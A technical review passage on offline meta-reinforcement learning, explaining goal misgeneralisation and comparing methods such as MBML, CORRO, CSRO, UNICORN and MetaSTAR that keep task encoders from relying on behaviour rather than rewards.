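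Goal misgeneralisation more closely describes what an observer sees when a cheetah runs the wrong way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for an agent that remains capable in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it pursues a different goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it must avoid obstacles to reach a coin, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

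Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without such levels, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it had not learnt to ignore the coin completely. However, *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, suggests that a standard agent's small advantage over a baseline might come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

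Langosco and colleagues also found that different parts of one agent can learn different proxies. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Similarly, a correct z in a context-conditioned agent would not guarantee that the policy responds to it correctly.

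A cheetah that runs backward at full speed in the forward task meets the definition of goal misgeneralisation, judged by behaviour alone, but its wrong goal has a different source from the CoinRun agent's. The CoinRun agent learnt one goal during training, and the reward it earns at test cannot change that goal because reward is not one of its inputs. A context-conditioned policy has learnt to pursue several goals, and z determines which one it pursues. If the policy itself works properly, supplying the correct z is enough to make the cheetah run forward.

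*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that falls between the two. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, an expert partner sometimes shows it the correct order, and the agent learns to follow the partner and remember the route. The agent also receives its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle notice when the route is wrong. But when a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent kept following it, collected one penalty after another, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

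This case is the closest to a context encoder that relies on behaviour over reward, although the behaviour is another agent's and Shah, Varma and colleagues classify the failure as a wrong goal, "imitate the demonstration". The agent learnt online from its own experience, which did not correct the shortcut because every partner in training followed the right order.

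## Breaking the correlation by changing the training data

A policy can keep relying on a misleading cue when no training example contradicts it. Several methods therefore add contexts in which the behaviour does not suit the task. In HalfCheetah-Dir, the recorded runs go forward in the forward task and backward in the backward task, and earn high rewards in both. Suppose we add a copy of each run with the rewards it would have earned in the other task, and label the copy with that task. The original and the copy have the same states and actions, so only the rewards can show which task each belongs to.

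BOReL makes such copies using the true reward functions. When those functions are unknown, the rewards have to come from a learned model or be drawn at random.

### A reward model for each task

MBML, the method of Li, Vuong and colleagues, estimates the missing rewards. For each training task i, it trains 20 small networks on that task's recording to predict the reward from the state and action. The recordings have task labels, so this step needs no task inference. MBML then takes a context cⱼ from another task j and replaces each reward with the average prediction of task i's networks. When tasks differ only in reward, it leaves the states, actions and next states unchanged.

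These networks may have to predict rewards for transitions unlike any in their own recording. MBML discards a transition if the standard deviation of the 20 predictions reaches a threshold (0.1 for the ant tasks). Networks trained on the same data usually agree on transitions similar to that data and often disagree on others, so disagreement suggests that the prediction is unreliable.

The relabelled context, written c̃ here, then enters a triplet loss, which compares three contexts:

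max(0, d(q(c̃), q(cᵢ)) − d(q(c̃), q(cⱼ)) + m)

Here q(c) is the encoder's distribution over z for context c, and d is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Training reduces the first distance, between the encodings of c̃ and a real context from task i, which shows different behaviour but follows the same reward function. It increases the second distance, between the encodings of c̃ and its original context, which shows the same behaviour with different rewards. The loss is zero once the first distance is smaller than the second by at least the margin m = 2. MBML averages this loss over all pairs of tasks.

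Let task i be "backward" and task j "forward". A forward step at speed 2 with a control cost of 0.1 earns 1.9 in the original context and −2.1 after relabelling. The real backward context contains backward steps at the same speed, which also earn 1.9. Suppose the encoder outputs a Gaussian with variance 1, centred at either 2 or −2. The divergence between the two possible outputs is then 8.

| What the encoder uses | Distance from c̃ to the real backward context | Distance from c̃ to its original | Loss |
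|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity alone | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Reward alone | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Velocity and reward together | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The encoder that reads only velocity, which FOCAL's loss accepts as a perfect solution, has the highest loss of the three.

MBML also adds an equal number of relabelled transitions from other tasks to the contexts used to train the encoder to support the value function. Li, Vuong and colleagues could therefore test a version that removes the triplet loss but keeps the relabelled transitions as input. They also tested one that keeps a triplet loss but searches for the most confusing real contexts instead of relabelling, and one with neither the triplet loss nor relabelling.

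The full method earned higher returns than most of these reduced versions, but in WalkerParam it did no better than the version with neither component. WalkerParam tasks differ only in the physical parameters of a walking robot, so their recordings probably overlap enough to leave little shortcut to remove. MBML still outperformed offline PEARL and another baseline there, which Li, Vuong and colleagues attribute to distillation. All these comparisons use each method's best result during training, which no one could select without access to the test tasks.

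Further checks suggest that the reward models were accurate. Their error was low on state-action pairs from another task, with or without the ensemble. In UmazeGoal-M, a maze with the goal near one of two corners, relabelling with the true rewards worked only slightly better than with learned ones. Changing the margin from 0 to 8 made little difference. However, the conditions were favourable because the recordings included the agents' early learning, and the running directions and goals of the ant and humanoid tasks all lay within a 120-degree arc.

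### Alternatives for a single transition

Yuan and Lu doubted that separately trained models would be accurate when recordings are small or barely overlap. They also argued that relabelling cannot turn a whole trajectory into one from a task with different dynamics, because a changed next state no longer leads into the next recorded step. Their method, CORRO, therefore encodes each transition separately. A second network then computes a weighted sum of the encodings and can give more weight to the more informative transitions.

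To train the transition encoder, CORRO draws two transitions from the same recording, with representations z and z′. It then makes 16 alternatives to the first transition, each with the same state and action but a different outcome. If z* is the representation of an alternative and S is cosine similarity, the loss is

−ln [ exp S(z, z′) / (exp S(z, z′) + Σ exp S(z, z*)) ]

where the sum runs over the alternatives. The loss is low when z is more similar to z′ than to any alternative. Behaviour cannot help here, because every alternative has exactly the same state and action as the transition that produced z. Yuan and Lu show that minimising this loss maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between z and the task, provided that the alternatives are outcomes that other tasks would really produce.

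CORRO makes alternatives in two ways. The first uses a generative model, trained on all the recordings together, to produce a range of rewards and next states for a given state and action. One task's recording can therefore fill a gap in another's. The second adds random noise to the recorded reward and leaves the next state unchanged. The noisy rewards may not match any real task, but this method needs no generative model.

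Yuan and Lu compared both methods with two others. One relabels using a separate model for each task. The other omits the matched alternatives and contrasts each transition with real transitions from other tasks' recordings. They used HalfCheetah-Vel and Point-Robot, a navigation task in which the best possible return is about −5 and a random policy scores about −9.

| Source of alternatives | HalfCheetah-Vel: training loss | Matched | Mismatched | Point-Robot: training loss | Matched | Mismatched |
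|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | 0.07 | −33.7 | −89.7 | 2.83 | −9.41 | −9.42 |
| Noise added to rewards | 0.83 | −34.3 | −84.5 | 0.54 | −5.19 | −6.39 |
| Relabelling by separate models | 0.04 | −40.8 | −245.3 | 0.04 | −9.22 | −9.27 |
| No matched alternatives | 1.20 | −34.1 | −97.6 | 1.46 | −5.24 | −6.52 |

The last row weakens the case for CORRO's main idea. FOCAL, which uses a similar loss on whole trajectories, scores −208 in the mismatched HalfCheetah-Vel test. Using single transitions instead accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement over that score, and the best matched alternatives add only the last 13 points. In Hopper-Param, a task family with varying dynamics, CORRO's published results come from the version without matched alternatives.

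Single transitions probably help because they increase overlap between tasks. A whole trajectory shows the speed a cheetah settles at, which nearly identifies its task. A single transition at speed 1 could come from a cheetah with a target of 1 or from one still accelerating towards 3, and the reward distinguishes them. Encoding transitions separately therefore removes much of the correlation without invented data. Some of the problem remains, because −84.5 is far below the same encoder's −34.3 with matched contexts.

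The generative model fails completely in Point-Robot. Its training loss in the table is 2.83, or ln 17, which is the loss of an encoder that guesses at random among 17 candidates (the true partner and 16 alternatives). As described earlier, the model had learnt something like a merged task, so its alternatives were copies of the original transition, and the encoder had nothing to learn from them.

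### Why relabelling helps in one paper and fails in another

With relabelling by separate models, CORRO scored −245.3 in the mismatched HalfCheetah-Vel test. Ignoring the penalty for effort, a policy that disregarded rewards could reach −150, and one that copied the collector's speed would score about −200. Yuan and Lu attribute the low score to the models' inaccurate predictions on unfamiliar data. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, because their dataset for this task family held 200,000 transitions, compared with 60,000 in the MBML experiments.

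The two methods use relabelled data differently. CORRO's loss uses artificial transitions only as counterexamples, so an encoder can reach a low loss by recognising them, without learning anything about the task. Errors in the next state can reveal which transitions are artificial, because Yuan and Lu had their models predict the next state as well as the reward, even though the physics was the same in every task.

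The Point-Robot results look like a case of this. The loss of 0.04 is nearly perfect, yet the policy did no better than a random one, even with matched contexts. MBML's triplet loss prevents this because a relabelled context must also resemble a real one. An encoder that only distinguished artificial contexts from real ones would place c̃ equally far from both real contexts, and its loss would stay at m. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in HalfCheetah-Vel the generative model's alternatives were almost as easy to recognise, with a loss of 0.07, and the policy did far better.

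MBML also filters out uncertain predictions. In its test, the policy collected its own contexts, whereas CORRO's test used mismatched contexts collected by agents trained on other tasks. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

A later method shows that separately trained models can work. In *Generalizable Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Data Limitations*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained one model of rewards and dynamics per task, using only expert recordings. Their method, GENTLE, takes states from all the recordings and uses the current policy to choose an action for each. The model for task i then supplies the reward and next state. GENTLE trains the encoder together with a decoder that must predict these outcomes from the state, the action and z. When the same state and action have different outcomes in different tasks, the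 decoder needs information about the task to predict the right one.

The table shows average returns on training tasks over eight runs, with each policy collecting its own context. In the middle column, GENTLE keeps the recorded actions.

| Task family | No relabelling | Relabelling with recorded actions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Dir | 91 | 1512 | 1526 |
| Ant-Dir | 207 | 438 | 596 |
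| HalfCheetah-Vel | −368 | −304 | −279 |
| Point-Robot | −12.8 | −16.9 | −13.5 |

Relabelling greatly improved the result in HalfCheetah-Dir but brought no improvement in Point-Robot. Without relabelling, the standard deviation across HalfCheetah-Dir runs was 727, so at least one run must have averaged well below zero, which means the agent ran the wrong way more often than not.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether relabelling can replace more varied recordings. They trained FOCAL's encoder on contexts from five stages of each agent's training but kept the expert recordings for its policy. FOCAL's return in Ant-Dir rose from 188 to 353, while GENTLE's barely changed, from 596 to 571, as expected if relabelling had already supplied the variety.

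### Rewards that no one recorded

Relabelling is most needed where the recordings of different tasks do not overlap, because the shortcut is strongest there. But relabelling uses a learned reward function, which is least reliable in those same regions.

How much this matters depends on how well a network can extrapolate. In the direction tasks, reward is proportional to velocity along the target direction, apart from small penalties, so a network trained only on forward runs can predict the reward for backward runs correctly if it extends the same straight line. In HalfCheetah-Vel, reward rises until the cheetah reaches its target speed and then falls, but if the recorded agent rarely exceeds its target, the data mostly cover the rise. In Point-Robot, reward likewise peaks at the goal, and few recorded steps go past it. This difference could explain why relabelling helped Zhou and colleagues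 so much more in HalfCheetah-Dir than in the other two families, but no one has tested this.

Suppose the target speed is 1 and a model has to relabel a step from a cheetah running at 2.5. Ignoring effort, the true reward is −1.5, but continuing the upward trend gives +1.5. An encoder trained on such data could learn the rule described earlier, "target speed = velocity − reward", which gives the correct target here (2.5 − 1.5 = 1). In a real context, where the reward is −1.5, the same rule gives a target of 4. Relabelling would then have strengthened a rule that is wrong even though it uses the rewards.

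An ensemble only partly protects against this kind of error. Twenty networks trained on the same recording may all extrapolate in the same way, and a filter based on disagreement would then miss their shared mistake. When the networks do disagree, the filter discards the pairs least like task i's own recording, which would have added most to the overlap.

Li, Vuong and colleagues respond to the circularity by arguing that the reward models need to be accurate only on enough state-action pairs to make the encoder use rewards. The small benefit of true rewards in UmazeGoal-M supports this. But an encoder can use rewards and still infer the wrong task, as in the example above, so whether the accurate pairs are enough also depends on whether they rule out simple but mistaken rules. Li, Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly dense rewards. If a recording shows only an agent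 walking to a blue circle, no model can determine from it the reward for reaching the yellow circle.

GENTLE's results give more direct evidence of the harm from model errors. With ten training tasks, the states are evenly balanced when nine come from other tasks' recordings for every one from the task's own. Zhou and colleagues tried several ratios in Ant-Dir. Returns were worst with no states from other tasks' recordings and improved when some were added. Ratios above three to one brought no further gain, and at twelve or fifteen to one, training became unstable and returns fell. They attribute this to errors in the models and settled on three to one, which leaves some correlation between states and tasks. The actions also remain informative about the task, because the policy that chooses them receives the representation of task i.

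Adding noise to rewards avoids the circularity because it needs no predictions. However, the noise carries no information about the real tasks, so an encoder can learn from it that rewards matter, but not what reward a cheetah would earn above its target speed.

### An adversary inside learned models

If tasks differ in their dynamics, changing one next state changes the rest of the trajectory, so a realistic context requires a new trajectory. Jia, Gao and colleagues generate such trajectories in learned models in *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2024). They consider relabelling sufficient for tasks that differ in reward, but the results from HalfCheetah-Vel and Point-Robot cast doubt on this.

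Their motivating example is a robot that balances a pole under normal or doubled gravity. In training, the agent under normal gravity earns a return of 100 and the one under doubled gravity earns 50. At test time, a weaker agent with a return of 50 collects the context under normal gravity. Its movements resemble those of the doubled-gravity agent, and FOCAL failed to identify the task reliably.

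The method, ReDA, first trains three models of each task's dynamics. A separate policy, the adversary, acts inside these models to produce contexts, and the encoder learns to identify the task from these contexts. The adversary is rewarded for making this harder, and the two train alternately. The same adversary acts in every task without receiving the task's identity as input, so its choice of actions does not reveal the task. In this respect ReDA resembles policy replaying, but it uses learned models instead of the real environments.

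An unrestricted adversary could confuse the encoder by moving to states where the models are wrong. ReDA therefore subtracts a penalty for model uncertainty from the adversary's reward. It also adds some of the ordinary task reward to keep the contexts close to useful behaviour. Jia and colleagues removed these components in turn on six datasets from a walking robot. The averages below are for contexts from stages of the agents' training missing from the recordings.

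| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| No learned models | 1557 |
| Random policy in the models | 1881 |
| Adversary without the uncertainty penalty | 1945 |
| Adversary without the task reward | 2191 |
| Full method | 2310 |

Running a random policy inside the models provides over 40% of the gain, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having the same behaviour in every task. The adversary adds more, but it loses most of its advantage over the random policy without the uncertainty penalty, so it also depends on staying where the models are reliable.

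Across all 21 datasets, the full method averaged 2845 in this test, compared with 2189 for the same system without augmentation. The average gain was about 730 to 750 when the recordings came from one or three stages of each agent's training, and about 490 when they came from five. These figures fit the expectation that augmentation matters less as recordings become more varied, though the gains differ greatly between robots.

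Jia and colleagues argue that differences in dynamics make the shortcut worse, but MBML's defences made no difference in WalkerParam. The breadth of the data may explain this discrepancy. WalkerParam had 30 training tasks and recordings of each agent's whole learning process, while Jia and colleagues used three training tasks and at most five stages of each agent's learning. With so few policies, an encoder can learn to recognise each one. Jia and colleagues' test was also milder than CORRO's in one respect, because the contexts came from agents from the same task.

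### Imagined experience for the policy

More recent methods use synthetic data mainly to train the policy. MetaSTAR, by Qian and colleagues, learns a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. It gives this model recorded experience from a task, and the policy then continues the trajectory using the model's predictions. A penalty lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings do not support, so training rewards the policy less for exploiting errors in the model.

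Qian and colleagues argue that starting from real experience also reduces MDP ambiguity, because the model can pick up transitions that identify the task. This works only if the recorded segment contains such a transition. If all the recordings fit one merged task, the imagined continuations can fit it too.

*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (PLATO) addresses tasks beyond the training range, such as a target speed higher than any in the recordings. The encoder may map such a task to a z that the policy has never received. PLATO creates such values by moving the representations of training tasks away from their common centre, with those near the edge moved furthest. An ensemble of models then generates a short trajectory for each new z.

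The policy learns from each imagined step with weight

w = 1 / (1 + λu)

where u is the disagreement within the ensemble and λ sets the degree of caution. If λu is 1, the step counts half as much as one on which the models agree, and if λu is 9, it counts a tenth as much. MBML's filter would either keep such a step in full or discard it. PLATO is also more cautious about rewards. Its critic learns only from recorded transitions, because errors in imagined ones would bias its estimates of future reward.

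None of this stops an encoder from inferring the task from behaviour. To prevent that, PLATO uses CSRO's encoder, which penalises information about states and actions in z without changing the recordings.

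## Removing behaviour from the task representation

CSRO uses a penalty to keep behaviour out of z. Other methods instead add a loss for predicting rewards and next states using z. A penalty can weaken the behaviour cue, but it may also remove real information about the task. A prediction loss encourages the encoder to use rewards but does not remove the cue. Both approaches are limited by how much the rewards add to what behaviour already reveals about the task.

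### Two sources of information

Li, Zhang and colleagues base their method, UNICORN, on their split of a context X into X_b (states and actions) and X_t (rewards and next states):

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b)

From this they derive limits on I(Z; M), the information that z carries about the task M:

I(Z; X_t | X_b) ≤ I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; X)

The upper bound holds because the encoder gets all its information about the task from the context. The lower bound holds only up to a constant that depends on the recordings but not on the encoder.

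In this account, FOCAL's clustering loss maximises the upper limit. CORRO, which contrasts different outcomes for the same state and action, maximises the lower one. CSRO falls between them. If λ is the weight of its penalty, minimising its loss pushes up

(1 − λ) I(Z; X) + λ I(Z; X_t | X_b) = I(Z; X) − λ I(Z; X_b)

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that CORRO should be more robust than FOCAL, because raising a lower bound on I(Z; M) guarantees progress and raising an upper bound does not. Their results don't support this. With mismatched contexts, CORRO scored below FOCAL in five of their six task families and about level with it in the sixth. CORRO also failed on Ant-Dir recordings of uniform quality, which they attribute to its generative model having little to learn from when tasks barely overlap.

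### An illustration with two directions

Suppose a cheetah must run forward or backward and both tasks are equally likely, so identifying the task takes one bit. A context is a single step at a fixed speed. The reward is +1 if the cheetah moves in its target direction and −1 otherwise. In the recordings, the cheetah moves against its target with probability e.

Direction and reward together always identify the task. The direction alone provides 1 − h(e) bits, and the reward adds the remaining h(e), where h is the binary entropy:

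h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

| e | Bits from behaviour | Bits added by reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reward adds even less information about the task when the context is longer. If the cheetah errs independently on 10% of its steps, the directions of ten steps provide 0.997 bits, and the ten rewards together add only 0.003. This fits Yuan and Lu's finding that encoders of single transitions resist the shortcut better than encoders of whole trajectories.

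The next table compares four encoders for a single step with e = 0.1. An encoder that correctly combines direction and reward outputs the task.

| What z contains | I(Z; X_b) | I(Z; X_t \| X_b) | I(Z; X) | I(Z; M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Task | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Direction and reward, side by side | 1 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1 |

An encoder that outputs only the reward captures no information about the task, because both tasks produce the same mixture of rewards. Yet it scores as well on I(Z; X_t | X_b) as the encoder that outputs the task. The supposed lower limit on I(Z; M) is 0.47, but the true value is 0, so the inequality fails unless we restore the constant. For discrete rewards and states, the constants dropped in the proof add up to the largest value that I(Z; X_t | X_b) can take. Once we subtract them, the limit guarantees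 only that I(Z; M) is not negative, which is true of any mutual information.

The upper limit doesn't describe FOCAL exactly either. I(Z; X) is highest for the encoder that keeps both direction and reward, but FOCAL's loss penalises that encoder for giving different z to steps from the same recording. The encoder that outputs the task does best on FOCAL's loss whenever e is above zero, though its advantage shrinks as e approaches zero. This may be why FOCAL made some use of rewards in the running tasks.

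All these methods are meant to approximate I(Z; M), but even the maximum I(Z; M) does not rule out the shortcut. I(Z; M) is measured on the recordings, where M determines both the task and the agent that acted in it. At e = 0, an encoder that copies the direction reaches the maximum of one bit.

A penalty on I(Z; X_b) has the opposite weakness, because it penalises even the correct encoder. At e = 0.1, that encoder carries 0.53 bits about behaviour because behaviour and task are correlated in the recordings. At e = 0, it carries a full bit. Direction and task then correspond exactly, so forcing I(Z; X_b) to zero would erase all the task information, whichever evidence the encoder had used.

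A better target would be I(Z; X_b | M), the information z contains about behaviour once the task is known. At e = 0.1, this is 0.47 bits for the encoder that copies the direction and zero for the one that outputs the task. But at e = 0 the task determines the direction, so the value is zero for both encoders, and no other measure computed on those recordings can distinguish them either.

Tasks with different dynamics complicate the split further. In a recorded trajectory, the next state at one step is the state at the following step, so evidence about the dynamics in X_t also appears in X_b. A penalty on information about states would discourage the encoder from using that evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested two task families with varying dynamics, and the penalty brought no clear benefit in either. The table shows average returns.

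| Method | Hopper-Param: matched | Mismatched | Walker-Param: matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 302 | 297 | 308 | 286 |
| CSRO | 310 | 301 | 310 | 279 |
| UNICORN-SS | 316 | 304 | 419 | 407 |

### Penalising information about behaviour

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, created CSRO by adding a penalty to FOCAL's loss. The encoder turns each transition into its own z, and the average over the context becomes the task representation. A second network, q, receives only the state and action and learns to predict the z of that transition. The penalty is the average of

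log q(zᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) − log q(zⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

where zᵢ comes from the same transition as the state and action, and zⱼ from a randomly chosen one. If states and actions reveal nothing about z, the network predicts zᵢ no better than zⱼ and the penalty is zero. The better the network can predict z from behaviour, the higher the penalty. The two networks train in turn, one to predict z and the other to make z harder to predict.

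Suppose that z in the illustration is either 2 or −2 and that q outputs a Gaussian with variance 1. At e = 0.1, the penalty is 4 for an encoder that copies the direction and 2.56 for one that outputs the task. At e = 0.01, the penalties are 4 and 3.84, and at e = 0 both are 4. CSRO's penalty therefore favours the correct encoder only to the extent that the recordings contain behaviour that contradicts the task.

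Gao and colleagues justify the penalty with an argument about a different quantity. They argue that the policy's return will not depend on who collected the context if z is independent of the exploration policy within a given task. The dependence between z and the exploration policy within a task is close to I(Z; X_b | M). But each of their tasks has data from only one agent's training, so they use state-action pairs as a proxy for the exploration policy and compare them across tasks, which gives I(Z; X_b) instead.

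The CSRO experiments include a comparison with FOCAL that nearly isolates the effect of the penalty, because CSRO without the penalty is essentially FOCAL. Both methods collected their own contexts in the usual way, starting from a random z.

| Task family | FOCAL | CSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Robot | −14.9 | −9.2 |
| HalfCheetah-Vel | −69.5 | −68.5 |
| Walker-Rand-Params | 247.5 | 319.7 |

In Point-Robot, where recorded agents move from the same start to goals on a semicircle, FOCAL scored −4.4 with recorded contexts, so the penalty recovered a little over half of what FOCAL lost by collecting its own contexts. In HalfCheetah-Vel, the penalty recovered about 1 of the 24 points lost. Gao and colleagues expected the largest benefit where agents for different tasks move in different directions, and their ablation results on Point-Robot and Ant-Goal support this. The gain in Walker-Rand-Params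 is harder to explain, because those tasks differ in dynamics and all the agents walk forward.

HalfCheetah-Dir should be the hardest case for the penalty, since skilled agents do opposite things in its two tasks. Mismatched contexts did hurt CSRO there much more than they hurt FOCAL. But if the penalty had simply erased the task information, the matched return would have suffered too, so the illustration does not fully explain this result. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their loss cannot completely remove the policy's influence from z, and CSRO also changes how it collects contexts at test time.

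ER-TRL, the method of Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues, penalises information about actions by a different route. The information that z carries about the behaviour policy is

I(z; π) = H(π) − H(π | z)

where H(π) is the entropy, or spread, of the recorded actions. The recordings fix H(π), so reducing the information means increasing H(π | z), the spread that remains once z is known.

To estimate that spread, ER-TRL trains a generative adversarial network. Its generator receives a state, z and random noise, and produces an action. Its discriminator tries to tell generated actions from recorded ones, which pushes the generator to imitate the recorded agents. If z identifies the agent, the generated actions for a given state fall in a narrow range. If z reveals nothing about the agent, the generator has to cover the actions of all of them. The encoder's loss combines FOCAL's clustering with

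−½ ln det Σ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the generated actions. The determinant grows as the actions spread out, which lowers the loss. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues criticise CSRO for assuming that z has a Gaussian distribution given the state and action, though their own entropy formula assumes that the generated actions are Gaussian.

In the illustration, let the action be +1 or −1 and the generator be perfect. The added loss is 0 if z is uninformative and 0.51 if z is the task and e = 0.1. If z copies the direction, the actions have no spread and the loss is 5.8, which is finite only because ER-TRL adds 10⁻⁵ to the variances for numerical stability. This is a much sharper distinction than CSRO's 4 against 2.56, but it disappears at e = 0, where the loss is also 5.8 if z is the task.

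ER-TRL has another weakness when agents for different tasks visit different states. The state alone is then enough to identify the agent whose actions the generator should reproduce, so the spread of the generator's actions no longer depends on z. The entropy term therefore has no effect on the encoder, even though the shortcut is especially easy to learn when states never overlap. CSRO's penalty still applies because it covers states as well as actions.

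On familiar tasks, ER-TRL beat FOCAL in all eight task families that Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues tested, with both kinds of context. Its average advantage on their 0-to-100 scale was 12.4 points with recorded contexts and 15.0 points when the policy collected its own. Most of the gain therefore appears even when behaviour reliably indicates the task. In Walker-Mass, where tasks differ in the weight of the robot's limbs, the gain with recorded contexts was 23 points. Resistance to misleading behaviour seems to explain only a small part of the entropy term's benefit, and the term may make z easier for the policy to use in some general way.

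### Predicting rewards and next states

UNICORN-SS, the self-supervised version of UNICORN, has no penalty on behaviour. It adds a decoder that receives z, the state and the action, and has to predict the reward and next state. Its loss is

L = L_recon + α/(1 − α) · L_FOCAL

where L_recon is the decoder's prediction loss and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The decoder already has the state and action, and how well these predict the outcome on their own is a fixed property of the recordings. Any improvement beyond that has to come from z, so a lower prediction loss means a higher I(Z; X_t | X_b).

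As Li, Zhang and colleagues write the loss, z comes from the same transition that the decoder has to predict. Copying that transition's state and action into z would be useless, but copying the reward would let the decoder predict it perfectly without any inference about the task. FOCAL's term discourages this because copied rewards would vary within a recording. Each term therefore makes up for a weakness of the other, as long as the recordings contain some behaviour that contradicts the task.

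Results from Ant-Dir allow a comparison of the terms.

| Encoder's loss | Matched | Mismatched | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering alone (FOCAL) | 217 | 173 | −20% |
| Reconstruction alone | 220 | 200 | −9% |
| Both (UNICORN-SS) | 267 | 236 | −12% |

Reconstruction alone gives about the same matched return as clustering, and its return drops less when contexts are mismatched, as expected if it makes the encoder rely more on rewards. It also needs no labels to show which task a transition belongs to. Adding the clustering term raises both the matched and mismatched returns by more than 30 points without making the drop between them much larger. Very high values of α lower the return again, towards FOCAL's.

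Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried limiting the total information in z, using the same kind of penalty as PEARL. As they raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5, the matched return fell from 215 to 162 and the mismatched return from 189 to 143, both drops of about a quarter. A penalty on all information evidently removes useful and misleading evidence alike.

The other version, UNICORN-SUP, replaces the decoder with a classifier trained to predict the training task from z. Li, Zhang and colleagues present this as a direct estimate of I(Z; M), the "real objective". This objective does not distinguish reward from behaviour, since the classifier can identify the task by recognising the recorded agent. They attribute UNICORN-SUP's lower returns to the small number of training tasks, 20 in each family.

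A prediction loss does less to make the encoder use rewards when z summarises a whole context. The loss requires z to identify the task, but the encoder can infer the task from behaviour instead of rewards. In the illustration with e = 0.1, a majority vote over the directions of ten recorded steps gives the right task in 99.9% of contexts. A decoder given the right task can predict every reward exactly, so an encoder that ignored rewards would have an almost perfect prediction loss. Its z would still be wrong half the time if a policy with no information about the task collected the context.

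This applies to *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, which averages z over 64 transitions and then uses it to predict several steps ahead. The method first compresses each state s into a latent vector x. From a starting x, a dynamics network D predicts the next latent vector, then feeds its own prediction back in for the following step, while a reward network R predicts each reward. Over H = 5 steps the loss is

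Σ γʰ ( ‖D(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − xₜ₊ₕ₊₁‖² + ‖R(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − rₜ₊ₕ‖² )

where h runs from 0 to H − 1 and x̂ marks a predicted vector. The method works best with an added contrastive loss that separates the tasks.

Predicting several steps ahead makes small errors about a robot's body easier to detect. If z implies legs that are slightly too light, the predicted position may be nearly right after one step and clearly wrong after five. In the direction tasks this advantage largely disappears, because the physics is the same in every task and only the reward network needs z.

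The method's theory divides the error in the estimated return into three parts: what the latent vector leaves out about the state, how inaccurate the learned networks are, and how poorly z substitutes for the true task. To measure them, the researchers trained extra networks that received the true task label. The error from z was the largest in most experiments, which supports the general view that task inference is the weak point. But all these networks trained and ran on the same recorded transitions, where behaviour matched the task, so an encoder that relied on behaviour would have shown little error.

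The method performed best on average across nine families of simulated robots and 30 robot-arm tasks. These were realistic tests of self-collected contexts, because the agent started with z at zero and updated it at every step from its own experience. In a cheetah family where both target speed and torso length vary, the method's z also separated the two factors better than one-step prediction did. However, the policy also acts on the latent vectors x, so better returns may partly reflect better information about the state.

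### MetaSTAR's world model

In MetaSTAR, Qian and colleagues put the encoder inside a transformer world model. At each step, the model compresses the current state and the previous reward into a latent vector. The transformer takes the latent vectors and actions so far and predicts the next latent vector and whether the episode will continue. A learned query at the end of the sequence gathers information from the whole history, and a small network turns the result into z. Training combines the prediction losses with FOCAL's clustering loss.

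The predictions come from the transformer's running summary of the history rather than from z, so only the clustering loss acts on z directly. The prediction losses can influence z only through the shared layers. They encourage those layers to represent rewards and dynamics, but the final network can still extract whatever best separates the recordings.

Qian and colleagues nevertheless prove that z becomes independent of the behaviour policy when the world model predicts well. Let ε be a bound on the average KL divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent vector. Their theorems then state that

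I(Z; X_b | M) ≤ ε

and that, within one task, the distributions of z under any two behaviour policies differ by less than √(2ε) in total variation, a distance between 0 and 1.

These guarantees are weaker than they look. The second is informative only if ε is below 0.5, but MetaSTAR's training stops reducing the divergence once it reaches 1. At that value, the guarantee allows a distance of 1.41. The proofs also assume that trajectories from every policy in a task lead to nearly the same distribution of z, which is close to what the theorems are meant to prove. When behaviour and task coincide in the recordings, I(Z; X_b | M) is zero even for an encoder that copies behaviour.

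The experimental evidence is stronger. MetaSTAR's performance in Ant-Dir dropped only a little when it collected its own contexts, and Qian and colleagues also tested it with sparse rewards, which make ambiguous recordings more likely.

| Method | Point-Robot-Sparse: recorded context | Self-collected | Cheetah-Vel-Sparse: recorded context | Self-collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 28 | 5 | 242 | 196 |
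| CORRO | 38 | 10 | 260 | 216 |
| CSRO | 13 | 4 | 169 | 137 |
| UNICORN | 40 | 6 | 238 | 212 |
| MetaSTAR | 42 | 21 | 296 | 260 |

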